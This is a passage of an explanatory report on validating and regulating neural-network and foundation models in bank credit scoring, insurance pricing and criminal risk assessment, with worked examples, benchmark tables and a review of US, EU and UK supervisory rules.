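The second reading fits the guidance better, because the agencies define a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. The exclusion would more naturally cover a chatbot that reads an application and writes an opinion on it. An automated agent that gathers an applicant's documents, runs a credit model and sends out the refusal might be out of scope as a whole, even though the credit model it runs is in scope.

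A second document now covers much of what the agencies left out. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, announces a framework for examiners that uses "super intelligence" as the new name for artificial intelligence. The framework itself (OCC, 2026) covers credit decisions, among other uses. According to a footnote, the April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and the new framework is more applicable to those that are either.

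A disagreement between a bank and its examiner about the label would matter little, since neither document contains enforceable standards. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks and treats the principles of model risk management only as possibly "instructive". It also suggests that banks may classify a system by the consequences of failure rather than by technical sophistication. On that basis, a model that denies people loans would deserve close scrutiny whether or not it is generative.

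The agencies may still write something more specific. In April, the OCC said the three agencies would issue a formal request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that regulators were already questioning banks in private but had not yet prescribed anything. The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The November framework is a guide for OCC examiners and does not replace the request.

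### Tests that need only inputs and outputs

Because there are so few firm requirements, much depends on which tests a validator can run. Validators can compare inputs with outputs, or outputs with later events, without understanding the model's weights.

| Test | Scorecard | Network with named inputs | Network that also takes raw payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-testing | Works | Works | Works |
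| Tests on subgroups | Work | Work | Work |
| Stress inputs | Easy to do by hand | Need many runs | Need invented payment histories |
| Sign checks | Cover every applicant | Cover only the cases tried | No sign to check for a list of payments |
| Significance tests on weights | Work | Have no clear meaning | Have no clear meaning |
| Refitting on the same data | Gives the same model | Gives a different model | Gives a different model |

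Outcomes analysis can catch serious faults in a network. For example, Baesens and colleagues found that TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults, an error nobody could have read from the weights. The analysis also works for each age group, region or loan type, as long as the bank has recorded which borrowers belong to it.

A network can be accurate overall but wrong about a small group of unusual borrowers, and such errors are hard to detect. Suppose it predicts a 6% default rate for a group of 500 people whose true rate is 8%. The validator expects 30 defaults and would normally investigate if there were more than 40. But a true rate of 8% produces 40 defaults on average, so the test would miss the error slightly more than half the time. With 2,000 people, the same test would catch the error about 19 times in 20. A validator who tests a hundred groups this way must also expect a few false alarms.

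A scorecard can be wrong about small groups too, but the validator can look for the cause in its points before the bank lends any money. A back-test can reveal such errors only after borrowers have defaulted, and it can't reveal wrongful refusals, because the people refused never had a loan to repay. For example, the network with one hidden unit approves some people with two missed payments whom it would refuse if they had missed only one. The bank would eventually notice the losses on those it approved, but it would not find out whether those it refused would have repaid.

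Validators can expose this kind of fault before launch if they choose the right stress inputs. If they vary only credit use, for an applicant with no missed payments, the risk rises at every step. The reversal appears only when missed payments change as well. The agencies have withdrawn their old advice to vary several inputs at once, but it was particularly useful for networks, and validators would be wise to follow it anyway.

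The number of input combinations limits how thoroughly a validator can test a model. With 30 inputs and ten values of each, testing every pair of inputs takes 43,500 runs (435 pairs with 100 combinations each), which a computer can manage easily. Testing every set of three inputs takes about four million runs. Testing all 30 together would take 10³⁰, so the validator has to choose which combinations to test and could easily miss a fault that depends on five or six inputs.

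When a model takes raw payments as input, validators have to invent the test cases. They could halve a customer's salary, double the rent or move every payment back a week, and check whether the score changes sensibly. These tests are reasonable, but if the edited history is implausible, validators may learn little from it about how the network treats real customers.

### Tests that need readable weights

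Validators can check how a scorecard treats every possible applicant by reading the sign of a coefficient. If the coefficient on missed payments is positive, another missed payment raises the predicted risk for everybody. With a network, they can only increase the number of missed payments for a large sample of applicants and see whether the predicted risk ever falls. A fall for any applicant proves there is a fault. If none appears in a million tests, a common fault is unlikely, but a rare one is still possible.

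Significance tests on individual weights fail more fundamentally because they estimate how far a weight is likely to be from its true value, and a network's weights have no single true value. The hidden unit contributed −2.5 × max(0, m + u − 1.5) to the log-odds, where m is the number of missed payments and u is the share of credit in use. The expression −1.25 × max(0, 2m + 2u − 3) gives the same result for every applicant, although all its weights are different. Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the predictions unchanged, and a layer of 20 units has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

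A validator can instead test whether an input improves the predictions by removing it, retraining the network and comparing the two networks' accuracy on new loans. This is arguably more useful than testing whether a coefficient is significant. But the two networks may differ partly by chance, so a careful validator would train several of each, which would be expensive for a model the size of nuFormer.

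### Training the same network twice

Replication is one of the simplest checks on a scorecard. The validator takes the developers' data, fits the model again and sees whether the coefficients match. They should match to within rounding error, because logistic regression chooses the coefficients that maximise

Σ [d ln p + (1 − d) ln(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over past borrowers, d is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid, and p is the predicted probability of default. This function has only one peak, unless some inputs duplicate others exactly or the inputs separate defaulters from everyone else perfectly. Any correct program that climbs it will finish in the same place, wherever it starts.

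The result changes if the data changes, as it did in Turner and McBurnett's simulation. But the validator knows that any difference comes from the data or a mistake, and can look for the cause there.

Training a network usually starts from random weights and takes the loans in a random order, and many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well, so a validator who repeats the training will normally end up with a different network. If the bank has saved its random numbers and software settings, the validator may be able to reproduce the original exactly. That would show that the bank's records are complete, but not that the decisions would have been the same with other random numbers.

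Two equally accurate networks can disagree about a surprising number of applicants. Suppose each network's score combines the same real information about the applicant with its own random error, and the errors have the same average size. The two networks then have the same AUC. If the scores follow bell curves and each network refuses the riskiest 20% of applicants, the share of conflicting decisions depends only on the correlation between the scores.

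| Correlation between the two scores | Applicants who get different decisions | Share of those refused by one network whom the other would approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.2% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 7.1% | 18% |
| 0.90 | 10.0% | 25% |

Even if the scores of two networks trained from different random numbers had a correlation of 0.95, more than one in six applicants refused by one network would be approved by the other, and no back-test would favour either network. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any bank's model, but a validator can find the real number by retraining the model several times and counting the applicants whose decisions change.

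The stated reasons for a decision can also change with retraining, as Hwang and colleagues found.

A bank can reduce the problem by averaging several networks. If it averages ten, and their errors are independent, the share of applicants who would get a different decision from another set of ten falls from 7.1% to about 2.3%. The bank must then run and document ten networks. Alternatively, it can send the disputed cases to a loan officer, so that the outcome would at least not depend on random numbers.

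### Validating a network that someone else trained

A bank does not need to retrain a tabular foundation model, because the weights are already fixed when the bank gets it. If the bank keeps the same weights, loan file and settings, a validator should be able to reproduce every score. But the validator cannot repeat the pretraining, which took place elsewhere.

Baesens and colleagues argue that foundation models change what validators have to examine. In conventional validation, that is a model the bank estimated from its own data. With a foundation model, it is a fixed outside system, the bank's past loan data and how it is processed, and the application that combines them. A good report on the outside system doesn't establish that it works for a particular bank.

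Validation could be split into two parts. The first would record the system's general abilities, its known failures and the origin of its pretraining data. This could be done once, centrally, and many banks could reuse the results. For the second, each bank would have to show that the system suits its own borrowers, that the probabilities are well calibrated and that the predictions stay stable when the loan file changes a little.

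The example with two possible mechanisms shows why the last check matters. Two of the four past borrowers had defaulted, and the ideal prediction for a new applicant was 45%. Deleting one of the defaulters from the file lowers the prediction to 34%, while deleting one of the borrowers who repaid raises it to 47%. With 40 past borrowers and 20 defaults, deleting any one borrower makes almost no difference. A validator could run this test on a real foundation model by removing loans one at a time, and should take particular care where defaults are rare.

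An ordinary model changes when the bank redevelops it, and SR 11-7 called for validation of any material change. A foundation model's predictions can change without redevelopment when the bank adds last month's loans to the file, or when the supplier releases new weights or updates its software. Baesens and colleagues recommend that banks keep a numbered version of each component and decide in advance which changes require a new validation.

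The old checks on vendor models fit this arrangement badly. Under SR 11-7, a bank was supposed to find out what data the vendor had used and whether it resembled the bank's own customers. Artificial tables do not describe any customers, so the bank instead needs to know whether the program that generated them could have produced patterns like those in its portfolio. Baesens and colleagues list a test for this among the unsolved research problems. Some other foundation models learn from real tables. If the training data included the loans in a public test set, a model's good results on that set may partly reflect memorization.

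Shared models could make supervision easier, because regulators would have fewer systems to examine and could compare banks' risk estimates more readily. But a fault in a network that hundreds of lenders use, unlike a fault in one lender's scorecard, could leave them all short of reserves in the same recession.

### Supervision in Europe and the UK

European supervisors have more control over the models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. A bank in the euro area needs permission before it can use its own default probabilities for this purpose, and EU law requires the estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". Under the rules, banks are also expected to use the same estimates when they approve loans, so the standard affects lending as well as capital.

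In July 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. The ECB expects these models to be adequately explainable and their performance to justify their complexity. A bank might be able to justify replacing a logistic regression with TabPFN-3, which had an AUC 0.049 higher in the 14-dataset benchmark. Replacing boosted trees would be harder to justify, because the gain was only 0.014. SR 26-2 contains no comparable test, although the Federal Reserve recognises that complexity makes a model riskier.

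The Bank of England's policy, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and is closer to the American guidance of 2011. It covers banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, and has separate principles for development, independent validation and governance. Banks sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity, and can treat a model that is hard to explain as more complex. An opaque model may therefore need more testing, but the policy doesn't prohibit it.

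In *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, argue that regulators may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks manage the risks. For capital calculations, they suggest limiting complex models to certain types of risk, or setting a floor under the capital figure that a model can produce. A floor limits the damage to the bank even when nobody has found the model's fault, but it does not protect borrowers whom the model wrongly refuses.

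The EU's AI Act focuses more on that borrower. It classes credit scoring as high-risk, but not fraud detection or models that score only companies. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must document the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and the test results. These requirements are closer to the American standard of 2011 than to the 2026 standard. But a provider can describe a transformer's general logic in a few pages without enabling anyone to recompute a score.

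For credit scoring, the provider also assesses its own compliance with the requirements, without outside approval. These duties were originally due on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission has proposed delaying them until technical standards are ready, or until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives lenders a reason to introduce a new network early and then avoid major design changes.

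## Will insurance regulators accept prices set by a neural network?

American regulators check insurance prices more directly than they check banks' credit models. In many states, a car insurer must submit a rate filing, the documents that show how it sets its prices, and in some states it must wait for approval before charging them. Most filings are based on a generalized linear model (GLM). A neural network would be awkward for reviewers because they have to judge individual price differences as well as the model as a whole.

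### A premium as a product of factors

An insurance GLM usually adds up weighted inputs to get the logarithm of the expected claims cost. Taking the exponential turns the sum into a product, so the insurer can write the whole model as a base rate and a list of factors.

Suppose the base rate is $400 a year, and the factors are 1.80 for drivers under 25, 1.25 for living in a city and 0.90 for a small car. A young city driver with a small car has an expected cost of 400 × 1.80 × 1.25 × 0.90 = $810. An older driver with the same car and address has a factor of 1.00 for age, so the expected cost is $450. The insurer then adds its expenses and profit. The factor of 1.80 comes from a coefficient of 0.588, since e^0.588 = 1.80. Many insurers fit one GLM for how often drivers claim (frequency) and another for the average size of a claim (severity), and multiply the two predictions.

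State laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The first two requirements mostly concern total premiums, which should cover claims and expenses without an unreasonable profit. Broadly, a price difference is unfairly discriminatory if it doesn't reflect a difference in expected costs. Some states also ban particular inputs, such as education or occupation.

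With a GLM, a reviewer can apply this rule one factor at a time. If the coefficient for young drivers has a standard error of 0.04, the data support a factor between about 1.66 and 1.95. An insurer that proposes 2.10 would be charging young drivers more than its own model supports, and the reviewer can ask why.

A network might raise the price for young drivers by 60% in a village and 120% in a city, and the increases might also vary by car. A GLM with nine inputs, each divided into ten bands, can be written down as at most 90 factors, while a network with the same inputs could produce a different price for each of a billion combinations. The reviewer could still compare predicted with actual claims for any group of drivers, but would have no single young-driver factor to approve or reject.

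As with default rates in credit, a classical model's predicted claims add up to the actual total in its training data, and a network's usually don't. The insurer can correct this by multiplying every price by the same factor.

### What reviewers ask for

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state regulators, has no power over prices but advises its members on how to review them. The main guide, the NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), recommends that reviewers check whether each input is related to expected losses or expenses, find out how the insurer handled missing and extreme values, and consider how the insurer could explain a price change to an individual customer.

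An appendix on GLMs lists the information for reviewers to request, in four levels. Level 1 is what a reviewer needs to begin, such as the data sources, the variables and how well the model fits. Level 2 adds detail for all but the most basic models, including whether national data suit the state in question. Reviewers request level 3 if they still have concerns, and level 4 if those concerns are serious. Level 4 includes the data before and after the insurer's adjustments. The NAIC expects insurers to already have more than half of this information in their records.

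The documentation should allow a qualified third party to judge whether the model suits its purpose. American bank regulators dropped a similar standard in April 2026, so under the written standards an outsider can now expect more from a car insurer's filing than from a bank's model file.

In 2020, the NAIC mentioned neural networks only as one of several techniques that would make oversight harder. It warned that parts of its list might not apply to other models, since some do not produce p-values, and left guidance on those models for later. It has since added appendices for penalised GLMs (which shrink poorly supported coefficients towards zero), generalised additive models and tree-based models, but does not appear to have published one for neural networks.

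A reviewer could reuse most of the existing questions about data for a neural network. The questions about coefficients would have no answer, and nobody has agreed on what should replace them, so two states could ask for quite different evidence about the same network.

### The NAIC's review team

Many state insurance departments have no actuary. They can send a filing to the NAIC's model review team for free. According to a draft NAIC manual (2025), the team writes a technical report that regulators in other participating states can also read, but it does not recommend accepting or rejecting the model. The team also does not test whether an input acts as a stand-in for an unlawful characteristic.

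The team gives priority to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states. It may make exceptions for innovative models from smaller companies, which might include a small insurer's neural network. But the draft had a checklist only for GLMs, with others to follow.

Two members of the team tested whether generative AI could do some of this work. For *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?*, Perez and Kloese (2026) wrote a 40-page filing with 30 known problems. They simulated a million insurance records, added 100 columns of random noise, and kept three of these columns in the GLM, labelled as purchases of guitars, actuarial seminars and Coldplay tickets. The filing proposed a surcharge for people who had bought the tickets and for anyone whose purchases were unknown.

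In April 2026, they reported how many of the 30 problems each of four AI models had found.

| AI model | First round | After new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 14 | 12 |
| Gemini | 5 | 10 |
| GPT | 2 | 14 |

The second-round scores probably overstate the models' ability, because Perez and Kloese had rewritten the instructions after seeing which problems the models missed in the same filing. They had also moved to a newer version of GPT. Still, more than one model missed that the filing named the wrong error distribution and the wrong link function, two of the three parts that define a GLM. Perez and Kloese concluded that AI probably shouldn't review a GLM by itself but could certainly help, since filings can run to thousands of pages. Stronger versions of these models have come out since, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI could do now.

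The trial also shows why reviewers value a readable model. The seminar and ticket columns passed the filing's statistical tests by chance, and a person would reject them only because they make no sense as causes of car accidents. In a GLM, each column has its own factor, so a reviewer can see how much a concert adds to the driver's premium. A network's list of inputs would include the same columns but not show how they affect the price.

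### Accuracy on French motor claims

Actuaries often compare pricing models on a public set of about 678,000 French motor policies. The models predict the number of claims from nine inputs, including the driver's age and bonus-malus level, a rating based on past claims. The policies average about one claim per 14 years of cover.

The usual measure is Poisson deviance. For a policy with y claims and a prediction of λ, it is

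D = 2[y ln(y/λ) − (y − λ)]

where the first term is zero if there were no claims. Suppose the model predicts 0.10 claims. The deviance is 0.20 if the driver makes no claim and 2.81 if the driver makes one. If the model had predicted 0.20 for the driver who claimed, the deviance would have been only 1.62. Lower is better, but accidents are largely a matter of chance, so even a model that knew every driver's true risk would score well above zero. Differences between models therefore look small.

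*Tab-TRM* (Padayachy, Richman and Wüthrich, 2026) collects results from several studies that used the same test policies. The paper's own model is a small network that refines its prediction over several steps. The pairwise interaction network, from *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025), adds up separate functions, each of one or two inputs. Each figure for a network comes from averaging the predictions of several trained copies.

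| Model | Average deviance × 100 | Improvement on the GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for everyone | 25.445 | – |
| GLM | 24.102 | – |
| Generalised additive model | 23.956 | 0.6% |
| Plain network | 23.783 | 1.3% |
| Credibility Transformer | 23.711 | 1.6% |
| Pairwise interaction network | 23.667 | 1.8% |
| Tab-TRM | 23.589 | 2.1% |

The 2.1% gain is larger than it sounds. Replacing a single rate for everyone with the GLM lowers the deviance by 1.343, and replacing the GLM with Tab-TRM lowers it by another 0.513, which is 38% as much. But the GLM in this comparison had no interactions between inputs, and an insurer's own GLM might well include some. Researchers have also tried many networks on these same test policies, so the best score may be partly due to luck.

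In one comparison, better inputs lowered a GLM's deviance by nearly twice Tab-TRM's lead over the GLM. *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights* (2025) reports a deviance per year of cover of 0.457 on the French test policies for a detailed GLM, and 0.475 for a cruder one that left out some of the inputs. The difference is about 0.95 on the table's scale, using the conversion factor given in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026).

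Networks also need a lot of data. In *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, Richman (2026) trained models on up to four million records from a real motor insurer. With all the data, the best network's deviance was 1.1% below the GLM's. With 200,000 records, a plain network did slightly worse than the GLM, though a more elaborate one was still 0.2% better. The GLM hardly improved after two million records, while the networks kept improving.

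### Boosted trees and foundation models

The table of French results omits boosted trees, the obvious alternative for an insurer willing to give up its GLM. Padayachy and colleagues cite a 2018 study of the French policies in which both boosted trees and networks consistently beat GLMs. The evidence doesn't show whether boosted trees or networks are better.

*Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?* (Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck, 2026) got a different result. Its GLM had a lower deviance on French claim frequency (0.296) than XGBoost (0.344) or the latest TabPFN (0.343). XGBoost may have done so badly because the paper used fixed settings rather than tuning it to the data. The GLM also did best on a Belgian dataset.

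TabPFN's weak result is more surprising, since it was the most accurate model in the credit benchmark. A likely reason is that it has no setting to make expected claims proportional to time insured. All else being equal, someone insured for six months should have half as many claims as someone insured for a year. The team built this rule into the GLM and XGBoost, but TabPFN had to learn the effect of time from the data.

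Both versions of TabPFN beat the GLM at predicting claim severity with only about 25,000 French policies to learn from, but XGBoost beat them both. On the Belgian data, the latest TabPFN was narrowly best. This fits the pattern in credit, where pretraining helped most when data were scarce. But TabPFN was much slower than the other models, and customers expect an online quote within seconds.

### What a lower deviance is worth

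A more accurate model can make an insurer money by changing who buys its policies. An insurer that charges risky drivers too little and careful drivers too much tends to attract the risky ones and lose the careful ones. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) suggests that cutting deviance by about 1% may be financially substantial across a large portfolio, but Richman warns that deviance can't be converted into profit without further assumptions about claim sizes, expenses and competition.

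Hedges (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework Bridging Model Validation and Loss Ratio in Insurance*, supplies such assumptions. Hedges, who works at the insurer Lemonade, derives a formula for the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims:

loss ratio = (1/M) × [(1 + ρ²/c²) / (ρ²(1 + 1/c²))]^(η − ½)

Here M is the insurer's mark-up on predicted losses, and ρ is the correlation between predicted and true expected losses. c is the spread of true expected losses, measured as their standard deviation divided by their mean. η is how strongly customers react to price. If η is 1.2, a 1% price rise reduces sales by about 1.2%.

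Suppose c is 2, η is 1.2 and a new model raises ρ from 0.70 to 0.72. The loss ratio falls by 3.4%, for example from 70% to 67.6%, which would save $2.4 million on every $100 million of premiums. Much of this saving would come at the expense of rival insurers, because the risky drivers who leave still have accidents.

Nobody has worked out what Tab-TRM's 2.1% would mean for ρ. A driver's true expected loss is not observable, and the correlation between predictions and actual claims is much lower than ρ because claims depend so much on chance. The formula also assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the driver's true risk. When Hedges simulated a correlation above 0.1 between the two, the formula's predictions were off by 75% or more. Networks may well be worth millions to a large insurer, but the French results can't confirm it.

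### A network that corrects a GLM

Actuaries have designed networks that keep part of the GLM, partly so that the result is easier to explain. The combined actuarial neural network (CANN) adds a network's output to the GLM's sum:

ln λ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ + f(x)

The coefficients β come from a GLM the insurer has already fitted, and f(x) is the output of a network that takes the same inputs. The developers can set the network's final-layer weights to zero before training, so that f(x) is zero for everyone and the model's predictions are exactly the GLM's. Training then changes f(x) where the GLM's predictions were wrong. Wüthrich and Merz's *Yes we CANN* says the insurer can let training adjust the GLM's coefficients as well, freeze them, or freeze them and let the model learn how much weight to give the GLM as a whole.

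If f(x) is 0.15 for the young city driver in the earlier example, the expected cost becomes 810 × e^0.15, or about $941. The network has in effect added a factor of 1.16 for this one driver. A reviewer could ask how many customers get a correction of more than 10% and who they are, and the insurer could promise to cap the correction.

But the list of GLM factors no longer describes the prices. If f(x) were −0.588 for every driver under 25, it would cancel the age factor, and young drivers would pay nothing extra even though the filing still listed a factor of 1.80. Freezing the coefficients guarantees that the reviewer can see the GLM from which training started, but it doesn't prevent this kind of cancellation.

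Padayachy and colleagues write that the design ensures the model never does worse than the GLM. That can hold on the training data, but a correction that fits past accidents too closely could still worsen predictions for new drivers.

*Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) compares CANNs that start from a GLM with ones that start from boosted trees. In the more flexible version, starting from boosted trees gave a lower deviance in all six tests on the French data, by an average of 1.1%, but made practically no difference on the Norwegian data. An insurer that wants the extra accuracy would have to give up the readable GLM, which was the main attraction for a regulator.

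### Coefficients that vary from driver to driver

Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, took another approach. They kept the form of a GLM but let a network choose the coefficients for each driver:

ln λ = β₀ + β₁(x)x₁ + … + βₙ(x)xₙ

In a GLM, the coefficient for youth is the same for everyone. In a network whose coefficients vary by driver, it could be 0.47 for a driver in a village and 0.79 for one in a city, which would multiply their prices by 1.60 and 2.20 respectively. The insurer can still write each driver's price as a base rate multiplied by a factor for each input. It can also plot a coefficient across all its customers. If the coefficient hardly varies, an ordinary GLM term would do, and if it is always close to zero, the input may be unnecessary.

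This gives the reviewer more than a CANN does, but the coefficients are harder to interpret than a GLM's. In a GLM, a positive coefficient means that the price rises with the variable, but here it may not. Suppose x is annual mileage in units of 20,000 kilometres, and its coefficient is 1 − 0.6x. At 18,000 kilometres, x is 0.9, the coefficient is 0.46 and mileage adds 0.414 to the logarithm of the price. At 20,000 kilometres, x is 1, the coefficient is 0.40 and mileage adds 0.400. Both coefficients are positive, so a reviewer who checked only the sign would miss that the driver with the higher mileage pays 1.4% less.

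Evidence on LocalGLMnet's accuracy is mixed. In *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025), its deviance for claim frequency was 0.2% higher (worse) than that of a GLM with banded inputs. *A tree-based varying coefficient model* (2024) sets the coefficients with boosted trees instead of a neural network, and reports results comparable to LocalGLMnet's and better than an ordinary GLM's. An insurer may therefore not need a deep network to build a GLM with varying coefficients.

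### General rules on AI

Regulators have also written rules about how insurers manage AI, whatever the type of model. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, and about half the states have issued it in some form. It tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing AI, to test for errors and unfair discrimination, and to oversee the companies that supply their models and data. It doesn't ban neural networks, but prices set with AI must meet the same legal standard as any other rates.

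In 2026, a dozen states began piloting an NAIC evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires for examining insurers. The questions cover how widely an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems carry the most risk and what data they use. Insurers' trade associations objected that the tool was too broad, duplicated existing examinations and did too little to protect confidential information. The tool could help a regulator find out that an insurer uses a neural network, but the answers wouldn't show whether a particular driver's price was fair.

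European Union law generally prevents national regulators from requiring advance approval of motor premiums, so an insurer can introduce a network without an American-style filing. In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI, aimed mainly at uses that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, which include motor pricing. EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain their systems' results meaningfully and to adapt the explanation to the audience. A supervisor may need a detailed account of the model, while a customer needs the main reasons in plain language.

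EIOPA also accepts that some models cannot be fully explained, and expects insurers to compensate with other safeguards, such as human oversight and limits on what the system may do. This makes networks easier to introduce in Europe than in a state where a reviewer must approve each factor, but it also means European customers rely more on the insurer's own controls.

### Ways into a rate filing

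There is little public evidence that American regulators have approved or rejected a neural network as the main model for car insurance prices. Only regulators can see the NAIC's reports and database, and insurers can often keep the details of their models confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether regulators have rejected networks or insurers haven't submitted them.

A network could appear less conspicuously in a filing as a sub-model, whose output is an input to the GLM. An insurer might use one to turn data from a driver's phone into a driving score with ten levels. The filing would list a factor for each level, and the reviewer could check these against claims in the usual way. But a driver could not tell from the factors what had caused a bad score. The NAIC advises reviewing sub-models in the same way as the main model, but for a network, reviewers would again lack guidance.

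Insurers can avoid that problem by using a network only to improve the GLM. Richman and colleagues used theirs to search the French data for pairs of inputs whose combined effect an additive model had missed. The most useful pair was bonus-malus level and car brand. An insurer could add a table of factors for that pair to its existing GLM, refit it and file it without the network. The reviewer could check the new factors like any others, although the insurer would probably lose some of the network's accuracy.

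## Would a deep network predict reoffending better, and what would a defendant lose?

American judges and parole boards use risk scores to help decide whom to release. Before trial, a score may estimate the chance that a defendant will commit a new crime or miss a court date. A sentencing judge may find one in the presentence report, which describes the offender's background, and a parole board may see one when it considers early release. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that probation and parole departments were the first to use such tools, to plan supervision and treatment, and that courts later began using them at sentencing.

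How much a score matters depends on the state. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 refusals by New York's parole board and found that 85% of the prisoners had low risk scores for violence and arrest. The sample was not representative, but it shows that a low score doesn't guarantee release there. In Louisiana, a 2024 law bars prisoners with a moderate or high risk rating from pleading their case before the parole board. A ProPublica story in Route Fifty (2025) reports that about 13,000 prisoners, nearly half the state's total, have such ratings, although some of them would not have been eligible for parole anyway.

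### A public table and a secret formula

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a set of point tables for use before trial. The foundation now called Arnold Ventures created it from 1.5 million cases, and Kentucky, New Jersey and Arizona are among the states that have adopted it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, reproduce the whole table for new criminal activity:

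| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 |

The total runs from 0 to 13, and a second table converts it to a scale of 1 to 6. A 21-year-old who had another charge pending, has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year gets 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, which is a 5 on the final scale. If the pending charge belonged to someone else with the same name, a defence lawyer could quickly show the judge that the total drops to 4 and the final score to 3.

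COMPAS is a commercial tool from the company Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Staff fill in 137 items from the person's file and an interview, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) quotes the company's published formula for the risk of violence. The formula multiplies each of five inputs by a weight, shown only as "w", and adds the results. The inputs are current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and history of breaking supervision rules. The last three each combine several answers, and the company has published which answers go into each but not how it combines them.

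As described, COMPAS is a weighted sum like the PSA. A defendant can find out roughly what goes into it but not how many points each input is worth.

### Tests of simple and complex models

Early comparisons gave courts little reason to prefer an opaque model. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) cites studies by Tollenaar and van der Heijden from 2013 and 2019 in which complex machine learning did no better than carefully built logistic regressions. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2017) reached a similar result with short point tables. Their study used older records of people leaving prison, and their models gave yes-or-no predictions rather than probabilities.

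In 2018, Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS with untrained people by having 400 online workers judge 50 cases each without knowing the defendant's race. The cases came from a sample of 1,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 47% of whom police arrested again within two years. Dressel and Farid found that models with only a few inputs performed well. In *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the pair had no independent sample to validate their results. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) later fitted a small logistic regression to the other Broward cases, and the regression had an AUC of 0.72 on those 1,000 defendants.

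Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough of these comparisons. They used data on about 250,000 people from Kentucky and 1,954 from Broward County to predict six categories of new crime over six months and two years. In Kentucky, a new crime counted only if it led to a conviction, while in Broward any new charge counted. The table gives AUCs for two of the categories over two years. The explainable boosting machine adds up one curve for each input and a few more for pairs of inputs.

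| Model | Kentucky, any crime | Kentucky, violent crime | Broward, any crime | Broward, violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 0.711 | 0.743 | 0.605 | 0.649 |
| COMPAS | – | – | 0.631 | – |
| New short point table | 0.708 | 0.744 | 0.624 | 0.655 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.751 | 0.777 | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 0.745 | 0.768 | 0.670 | 0.675 |
| Random forest | 0.753 | 0.777 | 0.658 | 0.671 |
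| Boosted trees | 0.759 | 0.784 | 0.655 | 0.676 |

Boosted trees scored highest on all twelve Kentucky tasks, but they never beat the best readable model by more than 0.015. In Broward, no method was consistently best, and most gaps between methods were smaller than the variation between test samples.

Whether readable models matched opaque ones therefore depends on how readable a court wants its model to be. In Kentucky, the short point table trailed the boosted trees by 0.051 in predicting any new crime, about the same as the gap between logistic regression and TabPFN-3 in the credit benchmark. A court gives up some accuracy if it insists on a table small enough to memorise, but very little if it accepts a set of curves.

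Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 defendants would be convicted of a new crime within two years, and that judges release the 8,000 with the lowest scores. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as in the lending example, judges would release about 1,200 future offenders with the PSA, 1,105 with the explainable boosting machine and 1,085 with boosted trees. Replacing the PSA with the explainable boosting machine, a readable local model, would reduce the number of future offenders released about five times as much as then switching to boosted trees, which are opaque.

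Where the training data came from also mattered more than whether the model was readable or opaque. Boosted trees predicting any new crime in Broward had an AUC of 0.659 when trained on Broward's records and 0.617 when trained on Kentucky's.

### Newer models

Wang and colleagues did not test a deep network, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a deep network or a tabular foundation model with a point table for predicting reoffending. The finding that readable models do about as well as boosted trees and random forests therefore still stands, but nobody seems to have tested whether they also match the networks that now lead in credit scoring.

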